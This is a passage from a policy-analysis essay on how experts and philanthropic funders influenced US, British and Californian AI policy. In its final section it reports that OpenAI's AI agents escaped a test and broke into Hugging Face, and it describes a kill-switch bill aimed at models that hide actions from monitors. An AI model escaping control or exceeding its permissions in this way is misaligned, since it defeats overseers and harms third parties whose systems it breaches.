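| Timing | Officials had restricted chips before CSET opened, and went further after its staff joined the White House | RAND's president called for action before the April grant; the reported drafting came later |
| Who first proposed the measure | CSET published the case for equipment controls in 2020, but officials were already restricting some equipment | Alstott published the main threshold first; the White House's private drafts might be older |
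| Agreement outside the funded network | Security officials in both parties; chipmakers objected | Leading developers had promised in July 2023 to test their models; critics disputed the emphasis on catastrophe |
| Departures from the funder's interests | Little immediate benefit to Anthropic | New duties for developers, but none of the stronger controls RAND wanted |
| Change of government | The controls outlasted Biden's presidency | Trump revoked the order |

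Decision-maker demand is the best-supported main cause of the chip controls. People from CSET probably helped design the rules, and Buchanan may have made them stricter or more precise. He and Matheny may also have persuaded senior officials to seek a larger lead over China, but this is unproven. Selective amplification explains how CSET grew large enough to supply senior staff. It explains Matheny's appointment less well, because he had run an intelligence research agency before CSET existed. There is no good evidence of funder direction.

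RAND's influence on the wording of the executive order is easier to establish. It very probably supplied draft text or detailed options for Section 4, and it may have supplied the 10^26 threshold. Biden would almost certainly have issued some order on AI without RAND, because his administration had already obtained voluntary promises from developers and published its own work on AI rights. Persuasion and selective amplification probably both contributed to the security provisions. Coefficient's money helped RAND expand its AI work, and officials took some of the resulting advice but left out its most demanding parts. Funder direction is less likely, though the October gift makes it fair to ask whether RAND expected more money while it was advising the White House.

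A few records could change these verdicts. For the chip controls, dated drafts from the Commerce Department and the National Security Council would be the most useful. A draft from before Buchanan's arrival that already had the final thresholds would show that he contributed almost nothing. A memo in which he proposed those thresholds to reluctant superiors would be strong evidence that he persuaded them. His assignment agreement and calendar would show when he began work on chips and whom he consulted outside government.

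To judge RAND's influence on the executive order, researchers need its drafts, the accompanying emails and the first White House version of Section 4. They also need to know who approached whom. If the White House asked RAND for text on a policy it had already chosen, that would suggest RAND was meeting a demand, whereas an unsolicited draft that changed the plan would suggest RAND persuaded the White House. Correspondence between Muehlhauser and RAND about the October gift could strengthen or weaken the case that the funder directed RAND's work. Cruz asked RAND to explain its role and identify everyone who had advised the government on the order, and complete answers would resolve much of the uncertainty. The White House's own records may take longer to obtain, because the public generally can't request them until five years after a president leaves office.

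### The order's revocation

Trump revoked the AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). In a further order, he told officials to review every policy and rule that agencies had adopted under the revoked one (Federal Register, 2025). The Republican Party had promised the repeal during the campaign, so the repeal is poor evidence about the quality of RAND's advice. It does show that the order lacked the bipartisan support that helped preserve the chip controls.

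In April 2024, RAND researchers Todd Helmus and Bilva Chandra warned that a new president could overturn the order and advised Congress to consider more permanent laws. Cruz quoted the warning in his letter as a sign that RAND was shifting its research to support Biden's policy. Congress had not put the reporting duties into law when Trump revoked the order, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

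## What happens when a government both funds the experts and uses their advice?

The American government kept its AI Safety Institute after Biden's executive order was revoked, but within five months it had renamed the institute and changed its priorities. Britain had already made similar changes to its own, larger institute. In both countries the government paid the experts, chose their subjects and used their findings, so the same officials could control the funding and make the policy decisions.

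### How Rishi Sunak came to host a summit

In March 2023 Sunak's government published a "pro-innovation" plan that left AI regulation to existing regulators, and the next month it set up an AI taskforce. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic visited Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak surprised them by turning from economic opportunities to risks and asking why they had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. The statement appeared on 30 May, about a week after the meeting, so either Sunak had seen it early or TIME's two unnamed sources had merged separate conversations.

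Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also briefed Sunak that year on whether AI threatened humanity's existence, according to New Statesman (2026). Sunak had a relaxed policy on AI, heard alarming advice after the shock of ChatGPT, and then acted, which fits expert persuasion fairly well. But some of the experts ran companies he might have to regulate.

Sunak had his own reasons to listen. He told a technology conference in June that "leading on AI also means leading on AI safety", which made caution compatible with his hopes for the British industry. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, Gill credited him with attempting global leadership. After the summit, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, Gill counted the attendance of Kamala Harris, Ursula von der Leyen and several technology leaders as a success, but doubted that voters would notice. Sunak therefore seems more likely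 to have been motivated by international standing than by votes.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The governments present, including China's, signed a declaration that stressed dangers from the most advanced models but also mentioned human rights, fairness and privacy. *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* (Perrigo, 2023) described the progress as limited but meaningful. Sunak turned the taskforce into the permanent AI Safety Institute (AISI).

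He later took a paid job as a senior adviser to Anthropic, one of the companies. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025), a letter from the committee that advised former ministers on new jobs, considered the appointment in September 2025. A job two years later is weak evidence about his motives in 2023, but it does suggest a broader problem, because ministers who expect such offers have a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

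### Who staffed the taskforce?

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became the taskforce's chair in June 2023 and reported to both Sunak and the technology secretary. He found one specialist in advanced AI in a department of about 1,500 civil servants. After eleven weeks, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced in its first progress report that its researchers had more than 50 years of combined experience. They had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and several safety organisations, including Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety.

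The taskforce also named six outside partners. Coefficient has funded at least three of them: RAND, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. A fourth, ARC Evals (later METR), came from the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano co-founded. Christiano sat on the taskforce's advisory board.

Byline Times (2023) objected to Christiano's position. When Coefficient made its grant to OpenAI, he was advising Coefficient and working for OpenAI, and Coefficient's Holden Karnofsky now advised his research centre. Byline Times asked the government whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, but it did not answer. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023), a briefing by the campaign group The Citizens, criticised Matt Clifford, the vice-chair of the board, who helped organise the summit as the prime minister's representative. Clifford was on sabbatical from Entrepreneur First,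 a company he had co-founded and in which Hassabis and another DeepMind co-founder had invested. The summit was unlikely to make that investment much more valuable, but Hassabis was advising the prime minister while the co-founder of a company he had invested in was the prime minister's summit representative.

The government can partly answer this concern by pointing to the board's membership. Three of its first seven members were national-security officials and another was a family doctor. The Collective Intelligence Project, one of the partners, lent its two founders to develop tests of social effects. By the end of October, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) had also recruited Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in social harms, and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Appointees had to follow the department's normal rules on conflicts of interest.

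A shortage of experts explains much of the rest. A government that wanted to test models for dangerous abilities within months had few places to recruit, and ARC Evals had already run such tests for OpenAI and Anthropic. But part of that small field existed because philanthropists had funded it. Selective amplification therefore probably helped determine which methods were ready when Sunak wanted them, even though the state paid the taskforce's staff.

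Critics could take part without changing the overall direction. *AI policymaking as drama* draws on Powell and McKelvey's own experience of British and Canadian consultations. In their account, researchers could contribute, but hype and a sense that AI was inevitable still dominated. Because the account is personal, it cannot show how often outside criticism altered a policy.

### Developers' influence through access

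Developers could influence the institute without funding it, because they controlled the models it wanted to test. In May 2023 the three companies promised "early or priority access" to their models. British officials then asked for the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model works. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, partly because other governments might ask for the same.

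Officials dropped the request after concluding that a chat interface was enough for the tests they planned and that friendly relations with the companies mattered more than winning the argument. The companies did agree not to log the institute's tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. In return, testers would not enter classified information. They could instead ask about a harmless virus, for example, and infer how much the model would help with a dangerous one.

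TIME reported that by January 2025 AISI had tested 16 models, at least three of the most advanced before release. AISI often kept the results private, and did not disclose whether companies had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, said that good relations with companies were hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". Public money protected AISI from developers' financial pressure, but it still depended on their cooperation. A law requiring access would have reduced that dependence. Labour promised binding rules for the biggest developers before winning the 2024 election, but GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer* reports that the new government pulled an AI bill from its first legislative programme at the last minute.

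### The 2025 changes

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that AISI would become the AI Security Institute. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, replaced the American institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation.

| | Britain before | Britain after | United States before | United States after |
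|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remit | Test advanced models and study their risks to security and society | Serious risks with security implications, including crime | Write technical guidance, test models and fund outside safety research | Test models, develop voluntary standards and promote American AI |
| Topics | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation and bias | The same except bias, plus a criminal misuse team | Weapons, cyberattacks and broader safety | Weapons, cyberattacks and foreign models |
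| Staff | More than 30 technical researchers in May 2024 | More than 100 technical staff | Unknown, but about a tenth of Britain's budget | Unknown |
| Publications | Some model tests, and open-source testing tools | The same, plus a report on trends in AI capabilities | Joint model tests with Britain, and draft guidance on misuse | Evaluations of Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, and further guidance |

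British ministers presented the new name as a clarification. Kyle (2025) told Parliament that it better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on", and Hogarth said the focus had been on security "from the start". But the government also announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that Sunak had asked the institute to examine social harms, and that the institute had invited grant applications on them. Hogarth himself had announced a research director for societal impacts, the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield, in *AI Safety Institute* (2024).

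Some new evidence supported a stronger emphasis on security. Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities* describes results from two years of the institute's own tests. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025. Some of those results came after the renaming, but the institute's staff would have seen the trend earlier. But AI models' improvement at hacking was no reason to think bias had become less serious. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British AI research body, told Meyer that evidence of discrimination was well established and that the government no longer seemed to treat it as a priority.

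Politics better explains the loss of bias research. Days before the announcement, Britain and the United States had refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and J.D. Vance had promoted "AI opportunity" in his speech there. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists". On the day of the renaming, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services.

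Pressure from Donald Trump's administration is unlikely to be the whole explanation. AEI's *The UK's AI Policy Pivot* (2024) had already described a move from safety towards adoption of AI in September 2024, two months before Trump won the election. The New Statesman traces the Labour government's commitment to AI to a cabinet meeting that November, where Hassabis was the guest speaker. He had also briefed Sunak, so two governments with quite different priorities had listened to the same expert. This favours decision-maker demand over persuasion as an explanation, although Hassabis may have emphasised different things to each government.

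The technical work largely continued after the institute was renamed. AISI now lists research on alignment, control, and models' ability to copy themselves or evade oversight, although Meyer thought the renamed institute no longer seemed to study the loss of human control over AI. It also still studies how AI can influence people's views. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that the report has a section on societal impacts, including people's use of AI for emotional support. Summerfield remains a research director. The institute has £66 million a year and priority access to public supercomputers, so ministers clearly did not want to close it.

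Voluntary testing for cyber and weapons risks also continued in the United States. CAISI's comparisons of American and Chinese models had a newer political use, because they could help officials promote American technology abroad. The comparisons could still be technically sound, since officials who decide what to test don't necessarily control the results.

In both countries, work on catastrophic misuse continued under the label of security, while work on bias lost support. Coefficient's network would probably have preferred that outcome to the reverse, though it had less reason to welcome the rejection of "doomsayers" or the emphasis on growth. There is no good evidence that the network caused the change, and the same pattern would appear if politicians found weapons and crime easier to defend as priorities than discrimination.

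### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also wanted a shared account of the science. Britain commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* and appointed Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Over 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published in February.

Governments and international organisations nominate an advisory panel, which gives technical feedback. The nominating countries include China but not the United States. A separate team of more than 30 people, led by Bengio, writes the text and decides which comments to accept. Senior advisers, companies and civil society groups also comment on drafts. The writers make no specific policy recommendations, and panel members do not endorse any policy by taking part.

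This procedure gives governments less direct control than they have in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC's scientific leadership selects its authors, largely from candidates that governments and observer organisations nominate, and member governments approve its main summaries line by line. Approval makes it harder for a government to disown the findings, but it lets diplomats weaken the wording. Bengio's team can publish faster and without such bargaining, but a government can more easily ignore the result.

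The AI report presents disagreement mainly as a range of possibilities rather than as signed dissents. For example, progress by 2030 could slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. The IPCC also attaches standard confidence ratings to many findings. Bengio's contributors include people who disagree strongly about AI's future. Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan were both senior advisers, and Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, one of the report's writers, argue that AI is a "normal" technology. Their participation gives the report a better claim to represent the wider field than a document by safety researchers alone would have, but contributors need not agree with every conclusion.

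Britain handles much of the AI report's administration. Nine of the 14 people in the secretariat work for AISI, and the rest work for Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. The Crown owns the text. The IPCC relies on voluntary contributions from its member governments and on authors it does not pay, so no single country dominates its secretariat in the same way. Philanthropic money also reaches the AI report indirectly, since some of its writers work at institutes that Coefficient funds, such as GovAI and Epoch AI.

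The 2026 edition describes rapid but uneven progress. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Several developers had released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Testing had become harder because models more often recognised when they were being tested. The edition also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt useless rules and those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm.

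Bengio narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI, which left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Britain had made a similar change a year earlier, and British officials ran much of the secretariat. But Bengio attributed the narrower scope to extensive consultation and a wish to complement a new United Nations panel that had a broader remit. The report also kept chapters on jobs and human autonomy, which a government trying to impose a pure security agenda would probably have cut. British influence on the scope is possible, but the evidence is circumstantial.

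### The House letter about NIST and RAND

American lawmakers raised a different concern, about the quality of the research the state would fund. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the American AI Safety Institute, planned to pay outside researchers. On 14 December 2023, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House Science Committee, with four colleagues, asked NIST how it would choose them. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, quotes their complaint that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and lacked the quality that comes from expert criticism.

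The members' summary does not name RAND. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) connected RAND with the letter, which cited RAND research in a footnote. RAND had also just attracted attention for its part in Biden's executive order. The letter is therefore good evidence that both parties distrusted the selection process, but not that NIST had done anything improper for RAND. The committee had also received advice from RAND, whose president, Jason Matheny, testified there in June.

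Three of the signatories still supported the institute ten weeks later, when they requested another $10 million for it (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024). In September 2024, the committee approved a bill to create a federal centre for AI research and evaluation (Tech Policy Press, *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee*). The signatories apparently wanted the government to have its own experts and to choose outside experts by competition.

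Senator Ted Cruz's complaint that same month was more partisan. In his letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, he cited two contracts that the Department of Homeland Security had given RAND for research on misinformation, one of them without competition, as signs that RAND served Biden's political aims. The contracts show that officials chose the topic, but not that they dictated the findings. Cruz also cited reporting that the administration froze millions of dollars for such research in 2022 after a public outcry. Public funding can therefore end because a subject has become embarrassing, regardless of the quality of the work.

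### How state money differs from other money

Governments can direct research openly. When British ministers announced that AISI would not focus on bias, they changed what researchers studied, which is ordinary funder direction. A philanthropist who did the same might leave no record except a private email. State direction is easier to detect because ministers answer to Parliament and departments publish accounts, but it can also be stronger, since the same minister may control a researcher's budget, job and access to decisions. AISI's current director and vice-chair both previously advised the prime minister on AI, so the experts have close ties to their main audience.

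Elections make state priorities less stable than those of a committed philanthropist. Coefficient's first grant to CSET lasted five years, while the American AI Safety Institute was renamed less than five years after it was founded. Stable philanthropic funding can protect unpopular research from politicians, but voters cannot remove a philanthropist whose priorities they dislike. Experts outside government can also criticise a minister's decision publicly, which civil servants generally cannot.

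Developers influenced the British institute mostly through their control over access to their models, which no grant could replace. Even generously funded government experts may need a company's permission to study the most important evidence. Independent evaluators funded by philanthropists face the same problem. Only a government can compel access by law, and Britain had not done so when it renamed its institute.

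## Why did California reject one AI safety bill and adopt another?

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced two bills to impose safety duties on AI developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. Wiener, Newsom and most of the campaigners were involved both times, so comparing the bills can help show what affected the outcome.

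### What the bills required, and who sponsored them

SB 1047 covered AI models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, publish a redacted copy, hire an outside auditor every year and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care that their models did not help cause a catastrophe, and be able to shut the models down. The Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that the state attorney general could have held developers liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety.

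Wiener had softened the bill before it reached Newsom. The original version would have required developers to determine that a model lacked hazardous capabilities before releasing it, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53*. It also would have created a new state regulator, which legislators replaced with a board inside an existing agency, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

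SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but applied most of its duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists its main requirements: developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. Like SB 1047, it protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute. SB 53 had no duty of reasonable care, shutdown requirement, compulsory audit or oversight board. Its maximum penalty was $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first violation that caused harm was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, which came to at least $10 million for any covered model.

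In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means they help to write it and campaign for it. SB 1047's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. In a joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), they called the veto a setback for responsible AI development. The Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which Coefficient has funded. Encode Justice, a youth-led group, has received money from the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder. Economic Security California Action is linked to the Economic Security Project, which Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes helped to start and which works mainly on economic inequality.

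The last two groups also sponsored SB 53. The Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm as a sponsor, but its two founders came from the same network. Nick Beckstead had worked at Open Philanthropy and led the FTX Future Fund, and Thomas Woodside had worked at the Center for AI Safety.

### Where the developers stood

| Developer | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it |
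| OpenAI | Opposed it and preferred federal rules | Did not endorse it; asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead |
| Google | Opposed it | Did not endorse it; industry groups opposed it |
| Meta | Opposed it, partly because of its effect on openly released models | Called it a positive step in September 2025 |
| xAI | Its owner, Elon Musk, supported it | Took no prominent position |

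Opposition to SB 53 was weaker but had not disappeared. GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reports that some of the industry's largest names spent millions on a last-minute campaign against it.

### The veto and the split among researchers

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that SB 1047 regulated models according to their size and cost and ignored whether they made important decisions or handled sensitive data. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, but he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted".

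Newsom's veto message does not fully explain why he rejected SB 1047. Its objection about small, dangerous models applies almost equally to SB 53, which also concentrates on the largest models regardless of how people use them. Earlier in the month of the veto, Newsom had said that SB 1047 might have a chilling effect on the industry, particularly on open-source development. SB 53 addressed that concern much better than it addressed the objection about size.

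Experts disagreed about SB 1047 in 2024, so officials who wanted to defer to them would have had to choose a side. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, opposed it. Li argued that it would discourage companies from releasing open models that universities and start-ups rely on, because it would hold developers responsible for other people's misuse and require a shutdown switch.

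Both sides had commercial ties. Li had co-founded World Labs, an AI start-up backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which fought the bill. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had co-founded a company that sells AI safety tools and could have gained customers from the bill. He gave up his stake after critics pointed this out.

### Newsom's working group

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked three people to advise the state on the most advanced AI models: Li, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. They planned to review recent research, publish a draft and invite comments, according to the *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024).

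The group published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) on 18 March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. The report had 23 authors, nearly all from the three leaders' own institutions. One of them was Deborah Raji, who had criticised Coefficient's influence in Washington. The draft's 24 outside reviewers included Bengio, the sceptic Arvind Narayanan, and one person each from CSET and GovAI. The AI safety network therefore had input into the report but did not run the process.

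Bommasani and colleagues relied on published research, developers' own safety tests and historical comparisons with tobacco, energy and the early internet. They received more than 60 comments on the draft, at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. The group kept individual comments confidential, but some organisations published their own. *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025), for example, discusses liability and insurance. None of the eight principles in the final version proposes new liability for harm.

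The final version includes more evidence of danger than the draft. Bommasani and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and Anthropic's decision to add safeguards to a new model because the company could not rule out the need for them. The researchers took no position on any bill.

They also said less about their own interests than about developers' interests. The opening pages list contributors by university or research institute and state that they acted independently of those institutions. Li appears there only as a Stanford academic, with no mention of World Labs.

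### The dispute over "evidence-based AI policy"

Li's outside interests had already drawn criticism. In 2024 she and 16 other researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. Her co-authors included Rishi Bommasani, later a lead writer of the California report, and three of its other contributors. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) pointed out that five of the 17 had ties to companies that the article did not disclose. Joelle Pineau was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and Li, Percy Liang, Ion Stoica and Gaël Varoquaux had each co-founded at least one company. A note added to the article in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name them.

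The complaint about disclosure is justified, since a policymaker could reasonably want to know that a Meta executive was asking for strong evidence before strict regulation. But the companies' interests varied, and Casper and colleagues found no undisclosed ties for twelve of the 17 authors, including Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a persistent critic of the technology industry. The undisclosed ties are a reason to read the argument more carefully, but they do not refute it.

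Casper and colleagues also disputed the argument itself, writing that existing evidence on AI is biased because companies choose what to disclose, fund much of the research, and benefit when officials wait for proof. Some harms are hard to measure or have no precedent. For instance, nine successful launches contributed to engineers neglecting warnings before the space shuttle Challenger exploded on its tenth. Tobacco and oil companies had used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

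The 17 researchers' claim was narrower than this criticism might suggest. They asked for a high standard of evidence when a policy is "highly committal", and they also wanted more testing, monitoring and incident reporting. Others gave further reasons for caution. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are not meaningful because there are no past cases to check them against. A rule based on a mistaken prediction can be expensive and difficult to remove. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz wanted regulators to establish first what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems.

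The two sides agreed on more than it appeared from their public arguments. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they work and what they document. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because the required documents provide the missing evidence. SB 1047 contained both kinds, whereas SB 53 consists almost entirely of process rules and includes at least five of the 15 measures that Casper and colleagues proposed. SB 53 therefore left out most of what the two sides disagreed about.

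Bommasani and colleagues then cited *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* when they recommended policies that generate evidence. They also used the tobacco and oil cases, but said they did not assume AI companies had the same motives. Casper and his co-authors had thanked Bommasani and Dawn Song, another member of the working group, for discussions.

### Which ideas came from the working group?

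| The group's advice | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Make developers publish their safety practices | Yes | Yes, with more detail about each new model |
| Protect whistleblowers, and consider including contractors | Employees and contractors | Mainly employees who work on catastrophic risk |
| Have independent outsiders assess risks, and protect researchers who do so | Annual audits | Developers disclose their use of outside assessors; no audits |
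| Require incident reports from developers and accept them from users | Developers only | Developers and the public |
| Do not rely on computing power alone, and avoid general measures of company size | Computing power and training cost | Computing power and company revenue |
| Keep thresholds up to date | Officials could revise them | A state department recommends updates every year |

Most of this advice was already in SB 1047. The best evidence of the group's influence is the reporting system, which accepts reports from the public as well as from developers. Bommasani and colleagues recommended accepting both and cited two CSET papers in support, so an idea that a Coefficient-funded institute promoted may have reached the law through a university group. But American health and cybersecurity agencies already used similar systems, and either the group or Wiener's staff could have copied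 those.

The group had warned that a small organisation could build an influential model, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown, but legislators still exempted developers with lower revenue from most duties in SB 53. The group also described outside assessment as essential. Wiener's July 2025 version of SB 53 required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in September.

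### Did the experts create agreement, or did the weaker duties?

The case for expert agreement starts with a statement by Li, Chayes and Cuéllar that SB 53 "moves us towards" the principles in their report (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). Li had opposed SB 1047, but SB 53 lacked the liability and shutdown provisions she had criticised, so she could have accepted it without changing her mind. Evidence that she or another opponent had come to favour duties they rejected in 2024 would support expert persuasion much better.

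The weaker duties explain more of the change. Most of the dropped provisions would have exposed developers to lawsuits, outside inspection or limits on releasing a model. Large developers were also already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and much of SB 53 required them to continue. Many companies remained unhappy, as the late campaign against the bill shows, but Newsom did not need all of them to agree. Anthropic's endorsement and Meta's milder tone made it harder for opponents to claim that the law would drive the industry out of California.

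The working group also gave Newsom political authority to sign SB 53. He had demanded evidence in his veto message, and he could now point to a report by respected academics, one of whom had opposed the earlier bill. His announcement described SB 53 as "responsive to" their recommendations. California legislators also cited the group in the text of *SB 53*, which states that the group "has recommended sound principles".

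The timing fits this explanation. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 with whistleblower protections and CalCompute, both from SB 1047, and added the main transparency duties in July, three weeks after the final report. He may have taken the idea for these duties from the report, but he had proposed similar ones a year earlier, so it seems more likely that he learned from it which of his old ideas Newsom would now accept.

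Governor Newsom's own wishes were therefore important in both years. He wanted some regulation in 2024, set conditions for it and chose his advisers. The experts probably improved the reporting system and made the law easier to defend, but there is little sign that they convinced him a law was needed.

Philanthropic funders probably mattered because their money helped keep professional campaigners in California after the veto, so experienced people were ready to support a new bill within months. This selective amplification had clear limits. Coefficient's network could not save SB 1047, and it got SB 53 only after legislators had removed the strictest parts. Nothing here suggests that a funder dictated the text of either bill.

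### How much can two bills show?

Too much changed between the two decisions to measure the effect of any one cause. Developers released more capable models, and Trump revoked Biden's executive order. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to restrict state AI laws, which removed an immediate threat to SB 53. That summer several large developers also agreed to follow a European code of practice that required similar safety documents, which made California's law cheaper to comply with. Newsom might have signed SB 53 in 2024, or vetoed SB 1047 again in 2025 even with the working group's report available.

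Bommasani and colleagues noted that New York legislators were already considering requirements for published safety plans and annual audits. The state had no equivalent of Newsom's working group, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed an AI safety law in December 2025, which shows that an expert group is not always necessary. However, Hochul had insisted on changes that brought the law closer to SB 53, so New York may have relied on the authority of California's experts as well as the text of California's law.

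Records from Newsom's office could be better evidence for deciding between the explanations than another comparison of bills. The most useful records would cover the office's negotiations with Wiener and the developers between June and September 2025, especially any messages about why the audits were dropped from the bill.

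## Did experts, funders or events drive the 2026 push to slow AI development?

California's SB 53 made large developers describe how they handle dangerous models. In 2026 the debate shifted to whether they should develop such models more slowly, or never build the most powerful ones. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Within eight weeks, American and British lawmakers had proposed measures ranging from an emergency shutdown power to a permanent ban, and the heads of four rival companies had called for a slower pace.

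The break-in best explains the timing. Years of earlier funding explain why so many people soon had reports, petitions and draft laws to offer. But the strictest federal bills were still in committee in November, and a few phone calls to President Trump had stopped a much milder measure in May.

### The order of events

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May | Trump postpones an order on voluntary government testing of new models |
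| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the attack on Hugging Face |
| 23 July | House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act and the Frontier Act |
| 28 July | About 1,300 laboratory employees sign an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research publish their investigation of the attack |
| 3 September | Senator Bernie Sanders announces a bill to ban superintelligence |
| 8 September | Alex Sobel MP introduces a British ban; Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a public warning |
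| 12 September | Dario Amodei of Anthropic calls for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agree |
| 14 September | Trump rejects the calls |
| 23 September | Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveil their bill |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign a voluntary accord |
| November | Democrats win both chambers of Congress |

The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after the disclosure. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a model that had escaped control. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and earn at least $500 million a year. The bill lists triggers, such as a model hiding its actions from monitors, and lets officials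 limit access before ordering a full shutdown. Few congressional offices could write all that in two days, so Lieu and Moran probably already had much of the text.

The Frontier Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require audits of AI developers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could also suspend work that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

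Sanders went much further, proposing to ban superintelligence (AI that exceeds human cognitive ability) and to pause advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. Individuals who broke the law could face 20 years in prison, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill in a personal capacity or under their own names.

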